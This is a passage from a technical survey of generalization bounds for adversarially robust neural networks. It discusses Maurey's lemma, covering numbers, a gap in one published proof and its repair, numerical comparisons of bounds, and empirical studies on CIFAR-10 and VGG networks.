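The proof draws the k vectors at random, using the weights in U as probabilities. Each draw V has mean U, so the average of the draws does too. Because the draws are independent, the expected squared distance between their average and U is (E‖V‖² − ‖U‖²)/k, which is at most 1/k. At least one possible choice of the k vectors therefore has an average whose squared distance from U is at most 1/k.

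For example, U = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) is a weighted average of the three coordinate vectors. With k = 4, the expected squared distance is (1 − 0.38)/4 = 0.155, so some average of four coordinate vectors lies within 0.4 of U. The best one takes the first vector twice and the others once each, which gives (0.5, 0.25, 0.25), at a distance of 0.07 from U.

The guarantee 1/√k does not depend on the number of coordinates. For k = 4, a vector with a million nonnegative entries that add up to 1 lies within 0.5 of an average of four coordinate vectors. There are at most (10⁶)⁴ such averages, and the natural logarithm of that number is about 55. For a grid with only two possible values per coordinate, the natural logarithm of the number of points would be about 690,000.

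The same idea works for matrices. Let W be a d × m matrix whose entries have absolute values that add up to at most a. Then W is a times a weighted average of matrices that have a single nonzero entry, equal to +1 or −1. (If the absolute values add up to less than a, one gives the spare weight equally to a matrix and its negative, which cancel.) There are 2dm such single-entry matrices, each with Frobenius norm 1. By Maurey's lemma, a/k times a sum of k of them lies within η of W in Frobenius norm if k is at least a²/η². The logarithm of the number of these sums is at most

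⌈a²/η²⌉·log(2dm),

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. This is the source of the log(dm) in the theorem.

For 512 × 512 matrices with a = 10 and accuracy η = 1, Maurey's lemma gives about 1,300 for the logarithm of the covering number, while the ball-covering estimate from the last section gives about 890,000. At η = 0.01, Maurey's lemma gives the larger value, 13 million compared with 2.1 million. This agrees with the lower bound of Deng and colleagues, because parameter counting gives the smaller estimate at fine accuracy.

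### The uniform covering number

Bartlett and colleagues apply Maurey's lemma to the product WX, where the columns of X are the inputs to a layer, so their cover can fail on attacked inputs.

In the longer version of *Bridging the Gap*, Xiao and colleagues therefore define a uniform covering number. Instead of fixing one data matrix, they consider every X with Frobenius norm at most some b. A finite set of matrices is a uniform cover with accuracy ζ if, for every such X and every W in the class, some member W′ of the set satisfies

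‖WX − W′X‖_F ≤ ζ.

The uniform covering number is the size of the smallest cover. Its logarithm is at most ⌈a²b²/ζ²⌉·log(2dm) by Maurey's lemma, because multiplying a single-entry matrix by X gives a matrix of norm at most b.

The proof for a whole network then resembles the ordinary one. For each training input, an intermediate adversarial example reduces the difference between two robust losses to a difference at one input the attack can reach. These n inputs form a matrix of Frobenius norm at most B̃√n. The first j − 1 layers multiply this norm by at most s₁⋯s_{j−1}, so the features that enter layer j have bounded size whatever the attack. A uniform cover for features of that size approximates layer j, and the errors pass through the later layers as before. Dudley's integral then turns the size of the combined cover into a bound on ARC.

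### A circular choice

The order of the choices in this argument causes a problem in Lemma 7 of the paper. The definition allows W′ to depend on X, and the proof uses this, since the number of times each single-entry matrix appears in W′ depends on X. But X now consists of intermediate adversarial examples for the original network and its substitute. Whenever the substitute has the larger robust loss, its intermediate adversarial example is a worst input for the substitute itself. Choosing the substitute therefore requires X, which can't be found until the substitute is chosen.

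A small example shows that the definition is too weak for this purpose. Consider a class of linear classifiers in the plane consisting of the zero vector and 16 unit vectors whose directions are 11.25° apart over a half circle. There is one training input, at the origin with label +1, and the adversary can move it anywhere within a distance of 1. For any input X in this disc, one of the unit vectors is within 5.7° of being perpendicular to X, so its score at X is at most 0.1 in absolute value. The zero vector always scores 0, so the 16 unit vectors form a uniform cover of the whole class with accuracy 0.1. But the adversary can move the input to the point opposite any unit vector, so the smallest margin is −1 for every unit vector and 0 for the zero vector, and the cover's error on this margin is 1.

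If X is fixed in advance as the worst inputs for the original network, the argument gives only one of the two bounds it needs. The substitute's loss at those inputs is nearly as large as the original's, so its robust loss cannot be much smaller. However, the substitute's loss could still be much larger at other inputs, as in the example.

No published erratum or comment appears to address this step. The theorem itself survives, however, and the repair needs only the tools already introduced.

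### Sparsifying the weights themselves

The repair, which does not come from the paper, is to apply Maurey's lemma to W instead of WX. This gives a sparse matrix W′ with ‖W − W′‖_F ≤ η, chosen from W alone. For every X with ‖X‖_F ≤ b, whether or not it depends on W′,

‖WX − W′X‖_F ≤ ‖W − W′‖_F·‖X‖_F ≤ ηb.

Setting η = ζ/b gives a cover with accuracy ζ and log-cardinality ⌈a²b²/ζ²⌉·log(2dm), the same as before. The proof uses the same finite set of sparse matrices and changes only the rule for choosing a member from it.

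The constants also change because a sparse approximation can have a larger spectral norm than the matrix it replaces. Let W be the 2 × 2 matrix with 0.5 in both diagonal entries and 0 elsewhere, so a = 1. With k = 1, every available approximation has a single nonzero entry, 1 or −1, so its spectral norm is 1 instead of 0.5. If this happened in ten layers, the product of the norms could grow by a factor of 1,024. One can prevent this by replacing each sparse matrix with a matrix in the class that lies within η of it, or discarding the sparse matrix if there is none. By the triangle inequality, the new cover has accuracy 2η. Starting with η/2 restores accuracy η and raises the logarithm of the cover's size to ⌈4a²/η²⌉·log(2dm).

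The rest follows the weight cover, except that one divides the permitted error among the layers as in the ordinary covering bound, with a_j in place of b_j. Write D = B̃·s₁⋯s_l and let m be the largest width, counting the input as a layer. For ζ ≤ D, rounding up raises the logarithm by at most a quarter, so

log N(ζ) ≤ (5·B̃²·log(2m²)/ζ²) · (s₁⋯s_l)² · (Σ_j (a_j/s_j)^(2/3))³.

This cover is accurate at every reachable input, so it also covers the smallest margins. The repaired proof therefore does not need the uniform covering number. It uses the weight cover, with Maurey's lemma in place of the ball-covering estimate.

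This derivation can also be used to check Xiao and colleagues' Theorem 8, which bounds the covering number of the network. Some exponents and products in the printed theorem, and in its choice of accuracy for each layer, look wrong. The product of spectral norms must be squared and the sum cubed, as in the corresponding theorem of Bartlett and colleagues. The permitted error in the output of layer j is ζ times that layer's share, divided by s_{j+1}⋯s_l. This product includes only the later layers because an error in layer j does not pass through the earlier ones. With these corrections, taking the square root in Dudley's integral gives the unsquared product and the power 3/2 in the main theorem, so the errors seem to be misprints.

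Dudley's integral needs a small adjustment because √(log N(ζ)) grows like 1/ζ, and the integral down to zero is infinite. Stopping at ζ = D/n costs an extra 4D/n and leaves an integral proportional to log n. The complexity of the smallest margins is then at most

4D/n + 27·log(n)·√(log(2m²)) · (D/√n) · (Σ_j (a_j/s_j)^(2/3))^(3/2).

For several classes, the ramp loss adds the usual factor of 2/γ. The resulting bound has the same rate as the published theorem, and its leading constant is almost the same as the 26 in the ordinary covering bound.

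### The dimension inside B̃

The bound in the theorem depends on the input dimension d through B̃ as well as through the logarithm. For ℓp attacks with p > 2, the attack term in B̃ is ε·d^(1/2 − 1/p), so under an ℓ∞ attack B̃ can be as large as B + ε√d, as in the weight cover. For p ≤ 2, the attack term is just ε. The claimed logarithmic dependence on d therefore assumes that B̃ is fixed.

This adds little on CIFAR-10, but for linear classifiers, ℓ1 constraints like those in the theorem remove the factor √d from the attack term.

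For a linear classifier, the newer bound can be much larger than Khim and Loh's. With one layer, its factors s₁ and (a₁/s₁)^(2/3) combine to a₁, so its main term is of order a₁(B + ε√d)/√n. Khim and Loh's bound for the same class is (s₁B + εa₁/2)/√n. For 784 equal weights of 1/28, images of length 10 and ε = 0.1, the numerator is about 358 in the newer bound, before its constant and logarithms, and 11.4 in Khim and Loh's. The attack accounts for 78 of the 358 and 1.4 of the 11.4. The newer bound is larger here because its cover controls the change in W only through a Frobenius norm, which is then multiplied by the Euclidean length of the input. It does not use the fact that the attack limits each coordinate separately.

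### Which standard bound it matches

The first version of the paper by Bartlett and colleagues, from June 2017, uses the entrywise ℓ1 norm of each weight matrix. The later version replaces it with the (2,1) norm of the transposed matrix, which is the sum of the Euclidean lengths of the original matrix's rows. They call this a strict improvement because the (2,1) norm is never larger and can be smaller by a factor of up to √d. The robust theorem matches the first version.

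The table gives both norms for four 512 × 512 matrices, each with spectral norm 1.

| Matrix | Sum of row lengths | Entrywise ℓ1 norm |
|---|---|---|
| One entry of 1, the rest 0 | 1 | 1 |
| One row of equal entries, the rest 0 | 1 | 22.6 |
| Identity | 512 | 512 |
| Entries ±1/√512, perpendicular columns | 512 | about 11,600 |

The change of norm explains why the repair does not extend to the later version. To use row lengths, Bartlett and colleagues rescale each feature by its length over the whole sample before they apply Maurey's lemma. Their set of sparse matrices therefore depends on the data, and under attack the data depend on the network. A cover that does not depend on the data would have to be much larger. If the sum of row lengths is limited to 1, the allowed matrices include all those with a single nonzero row of length at most 1, and these rows fill a ball in d dimensions. Covering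 this ball to within 0.5 takes at least 2^d points, so the logarithm of the cover's size grows in proportion to d. Under an ℓ1 limit of 1, it grows only like log d.

This does not rule out a robust bound with row lengths. Mustafa and colleagues' bound uses (2,1) norms, but the grid on the perturbation set introduces a factor of √d. For linear classifiers under a Euclidean attack, limiting the length of w is enough for a dimension-free bound. Whether deep networks allow a robust bound with row lengths and only logarithmic factors seems to be open.

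The ℓ1 norm can also bring back the dependence on width that the theorem removed. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the ℓ1 norm of an m × m matrix is at most m times its Frobenius norm, and the Frobenius norm is at most √m times the spectral norm. The last matrix in the table attains both limits, so a_j/s_j is m^(3/2). For l layers of this kind, the factor that contains the sum grows like (l·m)^(3/2). The spectral-norm version of the weight cover has a factor that grows only like m·√(l·log l).

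For the network with nine such matrices and a final row, and with 50,000 examples, the repaired bound is about 3 × 10⁸ in units of B̃/√n, compared with 68,000 for the weight-cover bound, whose formula contains the width explicitly. The repaired bound is thus almost 5,000 times larger, even though its formula contains only a logarithm of the width.

A sparse matrix can still have this problem, as the identity matrix shows. A matrix whose only nonzero entry is 1 has one nonzero singular value, also equal to 1, so the ℓ1 norm of any matrix is at least the sum of its singular values. A matrix that passes on m independent features at full strength therefore has a_j/s_j of at least m. The same is true of the row-length norm, since a matrix with one nonzero row also has a single nonzero singular value. Both versions of the ordinary bound depend on width unless most of each matrix's effect lies in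 a few directions.

If a_j/s_j is 10 in every layer of a ten-layer network, the repaired bound is about 330,000 at width 512, still about five times the weight cover. At width 10,000, the repaired bound is about 400,000 and the weight cover is 1.3 million. Replacing parameter counting with Maurey's lemma therefore helps only when the network is very wide and its weight matrices are close to sparse and low-rank.

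The ℓ1 norm also changes the comparison with PAC-Bayesian bounds. Bartlett and colleagues show that, on unperturbed data, the PAC-Bayesian bound with Frobenius norms is never smaller than theirs, up to logarithmic factors. Their proof relies on the sum of row lengths being at most √m times the Frobenius norm. The ℓ1 norm can be m times the Frobenius norm, so the robust PAC-Bayesian bound of Xiao, Sun and Luo can be smaller than the robust covering bound, by a factor of about √m for dense matrices like the last one in the table.

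Bartlett and colleagues' theorem also holds for every γ and every set of norms at once, because its proof divides the failure probability δ among a countable list of possible limits. The robust theorem fixes its limits in advance, but the same division would work there.

It also measures the distance of each W_j from a reference matrix M_j instead of from zero. For a residual network, M_j can be the identity, and a layer close to the identity then adds little to the sum even though its own ℓ1 norm is at least about m. The repaired cover also allows reference matrices, because one can apply Maurey's lemma to W_j − M_j and add M_j back to each sparse matrix without changing the number of matrices or their accuracy. The reference matrices must not depend on the training data, but they may be the network's random starting weights. In that case, the sum is small if training changes only a few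 weights substantially, however wide the network is.

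## The bounds compared on one network and on trained models

The bounds above cover different losses and measure the weights in different norms, so one cannot rank them by their formulas alone. A table of their assumptions and guarantees helps, as does evaluating them on a small network whose norms are known exactly. Experiments on trained networks can test whether the quantities in the bounds track the robust gap.

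### The results side by side

The table also includes a surrogate loss from Wu and Li (2024), *Adversarially robust generalization theory via Jacobian regularization for deep neural networks*. They add a penalty on the network's Jacobian (the matrix of derivatives of the scores with respect to the input) to the ordinary loss. For an ℓ∞ attack, the penalty is λεL times the sum of the absolute values of the Jacobian's entries, where L is a Lipschitz constant of the loss (at most 1 for the cross-entropy) and λ is a free parameter. They train on the same loss that their theorem covers. But the penalty comes from a linear approximation at the original input, so the surrogate is only approximately an upper bound. In the earlier one-dimensional example with slope 0.01 at x = 0, the linear approximation gives a worst loss of 0.001, but the true value is 0.501.

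The fourth column gives each bound's explicit dependence on width m, input dimension d and depth l, omitting logarithmic factors. Nearly all the bounds for deep networks also contain a product of weight norms over the layers.

| Result | Loss and depth | Main assumptions | Explicit growth | Effect of ε | What it limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues, Khim and Loh, Awasthi and colleagues | Robust loss, linear | Norm limit on w | √d under an ℓ∞ attack and ℓ2 limit, none under an ℓ1 limit | Adds a term proportional to ε | Robust gap |
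| Awasthi and colleagues, weight grid | Robust loss, one hidden layer | Lipschitz activation | √(dm) | Lengthens inputs | Robust gap |
| Khim and Loh, tree surrogate | Surrogate, any depth | ReLU, ℓ1 limits | √l | Adds ε times ℓ1 norms | Robust error |
| Yin and colleagues, SDP surrogate | Surrogate, one hidden layer | ReLU, ℓ∞ attack | None | Adds ε times norms | Robust error |
| Wu and Li | Jacobian surrogate, any depth | ReLU, no unit exactly at zero | Square root of the number of weights | Multiplies the penalty | Surrogate error |
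| Farnia and colleagues | FGM loss, any depth | Smooth activation, gradient at least κ | l√m | Multiplies the bound by 1 + εQ/κ | Gap under FGM |
| Gao and Wang | FGSM loss, any depth | Gradient at least κ | Small at low rank | Enters with 1/κ | Gap under FGSM |
| Xiao, Sun and Luo | Robust loss, any depth | ReLU | l√m | Lengthens inputs | Robust gap, but not ARC |
| Wei and Ma | All-layer margin, any depth | No training errors | Sum over layers | Lowers the margins | Robust error |
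| Xiao and colleagues, weight cover | Robust loss, any depth | Lipschitz activation | m√l, with m at least d | Lengthens inputs | ARC and robust gap |
| Mustafa and colleagues | Robust loss, any depth | Loss Lipschitz in the perturbation | l√d or more | Lengthens inputs, refines the grid | ARC and robust gap |
| Xiao and colleagues, ℓ1 cover | Robust loss, any depth | ℓ1 limits | None | Lengthens inputs | ARC and robust gap |

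A bound's explicit growth rate can be a poor guide to its size, even when comparing two bounds on the same loss. For one hidden layer, Xiao and colleagues call their weight-cover bound strictly tighter than the bound of Awasthi and colleagues because it lacks a factor of √(log n), but it has a larger constant. With equal norm factors, the weight-cover bound is smaller only if log(36n) exceeds about 1,030, which requires more than 10⁴⁴⁶ training examples.

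### Three layers of a hundred units

Suppose a network has three 100 × 100 weight matrices, reachable inputs of length at most 1 (so B + ε = 1), γ = 1 and n = 50,000. In one version every matrix is the identity, and in the other every matrix is dense, with entries ±0.1 and perpendicular columns. Both kinds of matrix preserve the length of a vector, so both have spectral norm 1 and Frobenius norm 10. The entrywise ℓ1 norm is 100 for the identity and 10,000 × 0.1 = 1,000 for the dense matrix.

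For several classes, the weight-cover bound on ARC is 48·(B + ε)·M₁M₂M₃·√(P·log(3l))/(γ√n). Here P = 3 × 100² = 30,000 and log(3l) = log 9 = 2.20, so the square root is about 257. The product of the Frobenius norms is 1,000 and √n is about 223.6. The bound is therefore

48 × 257 × 1,000 / 223.6 ≈ 55,000

for both versions. With spectral norms in place of Frobenius norms, the product is 1 and the bound is 55.

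The main term of the ℓ1 bound is (Σ_j (a_j/s_j)^(2/3))^(3/2)/√n, where √n ≈ 223.6. For the identity matrices, the sum is 3 × 100^(2/3) ≈ 64.6, so the main term is about 520/223.6 ≈ 2.3. For the dense matrices, the sum is 3 × 1,000^(2/3) = 300, and the main term is about 23. In the repaired version of the proof, the constant and the logarithms multiply these figures by 54·log(n)·√(log(2m²)), or about 1,840, so the full bounds are about 4,300 and 43,000.

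The weight cover can do much better than 55,000. Xiao and colleagues run Dudley's integral up to the largest difference in loss that the norm limits seem to allow, which is in the thousands here. But the ramp loss lies between 0 and 1, so the integral can stop at 1. With D for the largest possible score, the same cover then gives

ARC ≤ 12·√(P/n)·√(log(6lD/γ) + 1).

This variant is not in the paper. It gives 31 with Frobenius norms and 18 with spectral norms, because the product of norms now appears only inside a logarithm.

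| Bound | Identity weights | Dense weights |
|---|---|---|
| Weight cover, Frobenius norms | 55,000 | 55,000 |
| Weight cover, spectral norms | 55 | 55 |
| Weight cover, Frobenius norms, integral stopped at 1 | 31 | 31 |
| Weight cover, spectral norms, integral stopped at 1 | 18 | 18 |
| ℓ1 cover, main term only | 2.3 | 23 |
| ℓ1 cover, with constant and logarithms | 4,300 | 43,000 |
| Perturbation grid for ε = 0.01, without its constant | 690 | 760 |
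| PAC-Bayes bound on the robust gap, without its constant | 5.5 | 5.5 |

Every number in the table is above 1, the largest possible gap, so none of these theorems constrains the error of either network. Even for the bound of 18, it would take about 67 million training examples, over 2,000 per weight, to bring twice its value below 1. Removing the redundancy due to the symmetries that Deng and colleagues count would barely help here, since it would lower the logarithm of the cover's size at ζ = 0.1 by less than 2%.

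The two columns for the ℓ1 cover differ partly because of the choice of coordinates. If we start with the network with identity weights, multiply every input by the transpose of the dense matrix, and replace the first weight matrix with the dense one, the two changes cancel and every score stays the same. The multiplication also preserves distances, so a Euclidean attack of size ε has the same effect as before. The robust losses are therefore identical, but the main term of the ℓ1 bound rises from 2.3 to 7.7.

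With spectral norms of 1, the lower-bound argument through linear classifiers shows only that the complexity of the smallest margins is at least of order 1/√n, or about 0.004 before its constant, plus a term for the attack. Given the known bounds, the true complexity for this class could be anywhere between that and the trivial limit.

### VGG networks with and without adversarial training

A bound that is far too large might still be useful if it rises and falls with the gap. To check whether this happens, Xiao and colleagues trained 88 models, mainly VGG networks with 11 to 19 layers, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The adversary could change each pixel by up to 8/255. They used 20 steps of PGD in training and 40 in testing. Each training run lasted 200 passes through the data, with the learning rate dropping from 0.1 to 0.01 and then 0.001.

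For VGG-19 on CIFAR-10, they report four combinations of training method and test data.

| Training | Data | Training error | Test error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Unperturbed | 0% | 10.45% | 10.45 points |
| Ordinary | Attacked | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Adversarial | Unperturbed | 0% | 26.34% | 26.34 points |
| Adversarial | Attacked | 0.02% | 58.92% | 58.90 points |

They then divided the product of the layers' Frobenius norms by γ, again set at the 5th percentile of the training margins (on unperturbed images after ordinary training). The ratio was larger after adversarial training for every VGG network on both datasets. On CIFAR-10 it exceeded 10⁹, and for the deeper networks it exceeded 10¹². Most of the difference came from the norms, because the margins, though smaller after adversarial training, were all within a factor of about two or three of one another. Setting γ at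 the 1st or 3rd percentile gave the same ordering. The product of the largest ℓ1 row norms showed the same pattern at even larger values, above 10²⁰ for VGG-16 and VGG-19.

CIFAR-100 was a weaker test because the networks learned little. With all 50,000 training images, adversarially trained VGG-16 and VGG-19 correctly classified 19% and 21% of attacked test images, compared with 63% and 62% of unperturbed images after ordinary training.

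Xiao and colleagues explain the gaps by splitting each bound into two factors, C and W. C contains the sample size, depth, width, input length and ε, while W is the product of norms divided by the margin. In their reading, a larger W explains the rise from 10.45 to 26.34 points, since both gaps are on unperturbed data, and a larger C explains the rise from 26.34 to 58.90, since both gaps belong to the same network. They conclude that part of the robust gap is unavoidable and that better training might reduce the rest. They also suggest that the norms grow because small weights may be unable to fit the perturbed training images.

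### From an ordering to an explanation

The factor C cannot support this explanation. For unperturbed data, Xiao and colleagues use the peeling bound of Golowich and colleagues, where C is B√l/√n. For attacked data they use their own bound, where C is (B + ε)·h·√(l·log l)/√n. The extra factor of h√(log l) remains when ε = 0, so it comes from the method of proof. The attack itself adds only about 6% to C, as calculated earlier, while the gap more than doubles.

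The network with ordinary training also does not follow the predicted order. Its C is larger on attacked data than on unperturbed data and its W is the same, yet the gap falls from 10.45 points to zero. Xiao and colleagues reasonably set this case aside because the network fails on every attacked image. Still, it shows that an upper bound limits how large the gap can be but does not predict its size.

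The comparison of W between training methods is more convincing, since it uses one formula for both, but its strength depends on which version of the theorem is used. For VGG-19, which has about 20 million convolutional weights, the published bound falls tenfold if the ratio W falls from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁴. The variant that stops Dudley's integral at 1 falls only from roughly 1,520 to 1,480, or about 3%. Both bounds are valid and follow from the same cover, so the theory gives little reason to expect the generalization gap to change in proportion to the norms.

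Weight decay, which shrinks all the weights a little at every step, is closer to an intervention. For VGG-16 and VGG-19, Xiao and colleagues found that adversarial training with weight decay gave smaller products of norms and smaller robust gaps than training without it. When they increased weight decay for VGG-16 from 0.001 to 0.009, the gap narrowed but the training error rose. From 0.006 upwards, the 5th percentile of the margins was negative, so more than 5% of the attacked training images were misclassified and the ratio W was no longer meaningful. At 0.009 the network failed to learn, with 90% error on both training and test data.

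A narrower gap at strong weight decay therefore does not indicate usefully better generalisation. The smallest norm product observed in robust training, at a weight decay of 0.004, was 6.01 × 10¹², about three times the 1.90 × 10¹² from ordinary training. Although weight decay brought the norms this close, robust training still did not behave like ordinary training. The experiment supports using moderate weight decay in practice, but it cannot separate the effects of the norms and the fit to the training data, because weight decay changes both.

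Early stopping also complicates the comparison, because the gap between robust training and test error depends on when training stops. Rice, Wong and Kolter drew attention to robust overfitting in 2020, and stopping before it sets in became a standard remedy. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) shows that the gap is small up to the checkpoint with the best robust test accuracy and grows afterwards. In *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (2021), plain adversarial training ended with a robust error of 10.7% on training images and 62.8% on test images, and early stopping lowered the test error to 54.6%.

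Two checkpoints from one training run share an architecture and a training set. If the norm limits are wide enough to include both, they belong to the same class and have the same ARC, so the theorem gives them the same bound even when one has a much larger gap. Their bounds can differ only through norms and margins measured after training. Using measured values is valid if the proof covers a list of possible limits at once, as Bartlett and colleagues' proof does, but then explaining the difference in gaps depends on how training changes the norms, which the theorem does not describe.

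### What correlates with the gap

A few VGG networks are not enough to tell whether norms track the robust generalisation gap when many factors vary at once. For *Fantastic Robustness Measures* (2023), Kim, Park and colleagues trained 1,344 networks on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, varying the architecture (ResNet-18 and two wide residual networks), training method, number of attack steps, optimiser, batch size, data augmentation, extra data and early stopping. Under a 10-step PGD attack, the gap ranged from 0 to 70 percentage points.

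They compared the rankings by measure and by gap using Kendall's coefficient. This is the share of network pairs in which the network with the larger measure also has the larger gap, minus the share in which it does not. A coefficient of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no relation.

| Measure | All networks | Average within one architecture |
|---|---|---|
| Product of Frobenius norms | 0.18 | 0.37 |
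| Product of spectral norms | −0.13 | 0.03 |
| Distance from starting weights | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Path norm | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Number of weights | −0.03 | not applicable |
| Average margin on attacked training images | 0.79 | 0.79 |

A coefficient of 0.37 means the network with the larger Frobenius product had the larger gap in about 68% of pairs. This supports the direction Xiao and colleagues found, but only among networks of one architecture. The logarithm of the product was roughly 50 to 100 for ResNet-18 and 140 to 200 for one of the wide networks, so across architectures the product mostly reflects network size. The product of spectral norms, which appears in the tighter theorems, was almost unrelated to the gap.

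The correlations may be weak partly because residual networks like these normally use batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's output and so cancels the scale of its weights. A layer's norm can then change without changing the function. The theorems cover networks without such layers, so the weak correlations do not refute them, but raw norm products are a poor guide to the networks people actually train.

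The result for the margin seems to contradict the theory. Every bound has γ in the denominator, so larger margins should mean smaller gaps. But Kim and colleagues found that networks with larger average margins on attacked training images, measured in predicted probabilities, had larger gaps in about 90% of pairs. This is probably because a network that has not fitted its training data has small margins there and also little room for a gap. A measure based on the inverse of the 10th percentile of the margins, which is closer to the γ of the theorems, had a coefficient of 0.35, with the sign the theory predicts.

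How closely the networks fit the attacked training images could also explain part of the correlation with norms. When Kim and colleagues grouped networks by their average loss on these images, the coefficient for the Frobenius product averaged only 0.11 within groups. This comparison mixes architectures, which weakens the coefficient for the reason above, so it does not show that fit explains the whole correlation. When networks differed only in early stopping, the coefficient averaged 0.37 with a standard deviation of 0.69. The norms therefore give some indication of overfitting within a training setup, but not a reliable one.

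Within the groups of similar loss, the best single indicator was the size of the loss gradient with respect to the input, at −0.35. Larger gradients went with smaller gaps. Wu and Li, who penalise the Jacobian, report that smaller Jacobians improved robust generalisation on MNIST. The two findings do not necessarily conflict, because the first concerns the derivative of the loss and the second the derivative of the scores. Wu and Li point out that the loss gradient is small whenever the loss is small, even if the scores change quickly with the input.

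Kim and colleagues repeated the analysis on more than 100 published robust networks. Among networks with the same architecture, the Frobenius product had an average coefficient of 0.12 on CIFAR-10 and 0.30 on CIFAR-100, with standard deviations at least as large as the averages. The record of these networks' training settings was incomplete, so other differences between them may have hidden a relation.

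*Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019) studied ordinary training and found that many norm-based measures correlate negatively with generalisation. It also warned that even a good correlation need not be causal. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020), also on ordinary training, tested whether a measure predicts the effect of each separate change in the training setup. Norm-based measures did better than others when the learning rate changed, but no measure reliably predicted the effect of changing width or depth.

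### Adding curvature or distance to the boundary

Flatness measures describe how much the loss rises when the weights change slightly. Both the 2020 paper on weight perturbation and the 2021 paper on flat minima found flatter solutions where robust generalisation was better. Kim and colleagues found little or no such relation in their larger collection of networks. Among well-fitted networks trained without early stopping, they found that sharper ones had smaller robust generalisation gaps. Part of the disagreement arises because the studies measured different outcomes. The 2021 paper mainly relates flatness to robust loss on test data, and Kim and colleagues also found that that paper's average-case flatness measure predicts robust accuracy better than it predicts the gap.

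Xu and Zhang (2024), in *Understanding Adversarially Robust Generalization via Weight-Curvature Index*, combine norms with flatness. They start from a PAC-Bayes bound in which Gaussian noise of variance σ² on the weights of a layer contributes two terms,

‖W‖_F²/(2λσ²) + σ²·Tr(H).

H is the matrix of second derivatives of the robust training loss with respect to that layer's weights, Tr(H) is the sum of its diagonal entries, and λ is a parameter of the bound. More noise (a larger σ²) lowers the first term and raises the second. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, where it is √(2/λ)·‖W‖_F·√(Tr(H)). The index adds ‖W‖_F·√(Tr(H)) over the layers, so norms are added instead of multiplied, and a large weight matrix contributes little if the loss is flat around it.

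Xu and Zhang report that the index correlates strongly with the robust gap during adversarial training, and they improved robustness by adjusting the learning rate according to it. The index is not a guarantee, because its derivation replaces the loss with a quadratic approximation near a point where the gradient is negligible and drops a term that compares the trained network with its noisy copies on new data. This may well make it a better diagnostic than a norm product, but it lacks the certainty that a bound on ARC is supposed to provide.

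von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, put robustness into the Rademacher bound itself. They define the class stability S of a two-class classifier as the average distance from an input to the decision boundary. For a finite class F in which every classifier has stability above S, and for data whose distribution satisfies a concentration condition called isoperimetry, the main term of their sharper bound is proportional to

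(1/S)·√(log|F|/(nd)).

For a network with p weights stored at fixed precision, log|F| is roughly proportional to p. A large network can still have a small complexity if its decision boundary is far from most inputs. The theorem concerns ordinary error, so it does not bound the robust gap. In experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, stability and test accuracy both rose with width, whereas norm-based measures were largely uninformative. The result explains why a large average distance to the boundary can help even though Kim and colleagues found larger gaps at larger training margins. Stability averages this distance over the data distribution, whereas a network can have large margins only on its training images.

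### From a gap to a lower bound on complexity

The generalisation theorem also bounds complexity from below. If some network in a class has a large robust gap, the complexity of the robust losses must be large enough to permit it. This is how VGG-19's error implied an ARC of at least about 0.26. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) uses the same step to connect robust generalisation with the law of robustness, which describes how steep a function must be to fit noisy data.

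They consider regression with labels between −1 and 1, squared loss, and all functions whose value changes by at most L per unit of distance. Let σ² be the average variance of the label given the input. No function can have an expected loss below σ² on new data. If a function's training loss without an attack is r₀, an attack of radius ρ can move each prediction by at most Lρ, so the robust training loss is at most (√r₀ + Lρ)². The robust gap is therefore at least

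σ² − (√r₀ + Lρ)².

If a function fits noisy labels perfectly, with σ² = 0.25 and Lρ = 0.1, its robust gap is at least 0.25 − 0.01 = 0.24. With n = 50,000 and a failure probability of 0.01, the confidence term is about 0.027, so the average complexity of the robust losses is at least (0.24 − 0.027)/2, or about 0.11.

To get an upper bound, More and colleagues note that the largest and smallest values of f within distance ρ of x are functions of x that change by at most L per unit of distance. The robust squared loss is the larger of the squared errors of these two functions, so the complexity of the robust losses is at most twice that of the ordinary losses. Comparing this with the lower bound shows that L must grow at least like n^(1/d), the same rate as without an attack. When they restrict the class to functions with small robust loss, their bound on L does depend on ρ.

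The factor of two is simple compared with the elaborate covers that deep networks require, but it relies on the class containing every function with the given Lipschitz constant. The smallest score of a network over B(x) is generally not the score of another network with the same weight limits, so the argument does not bound ARC for networks in terms of their ordinary complexity. The rate is also weak in high dimensions. For n = 50,000, n^(1/d) is about 224 in two dimensions but only 1.004 in the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10. The generalisation gap in this argument comes from noisy labels, and raising ρ lowers the guaranteed gap, so the result does not explain why attacks make generalisation worse.

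### Bounds that follow the training procedure

Algorithmic stability, the main alternative to bounding a whole class, depends on how the network was trained. It is unrelated to the class stability of von Berg and colleagues. A training algorithm is β-stable if replacing one training example changes the expected loss on any input by at most β. The expected generalisation gap is then at most β, regardless of how many other networks the architecture could represent. To bound β, one compares two runs of the algorithm on datasets that differ in one example and bounds the distance between their weights.

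Adversarial training makes this harder because the robust loss has kinks where the worst input jumps. In the earlier two-unit example, lowering the robust loss means lowering max(a, b). Suppose one run has (a, b) = (1.01, 1) and the other has (0.99, 1). A gradient step of length 0.1 lowers a in the first run and b in the second, so the distance between their weights grows from 0.02 to about 0.13. On a smooth loss, two nearby points have nearly equal gradients, so a single step cannot separate them this quickly. Xiao and colleagues cite several stability analyses that trace poor robust generalisation to this lack of smoothness.

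The drift builds up over many steps, so early stopping has a direct role in stability bounds that it does not have in ARC bounds. *Stability and Generalization of Adversarial Training for Shallow Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wang and Arora, 2024) proves a stability bound for networks with one hidden layer and a smooth activation. The bound makes no assumption about the data distribution and holds for any starting weights if the network is wide enough. Early stopping controls its size. The paper improves the bound by smoothing the loss with a Moreau envelope, which replaces the loss at weights w with the smallest value, over all weights v, of the loss at v plus a multiple of ‖v − w‖². This rounds off kinks like the one in max(a, b). The theorem does not cover the deep ReLU networks in the VGG experiments.
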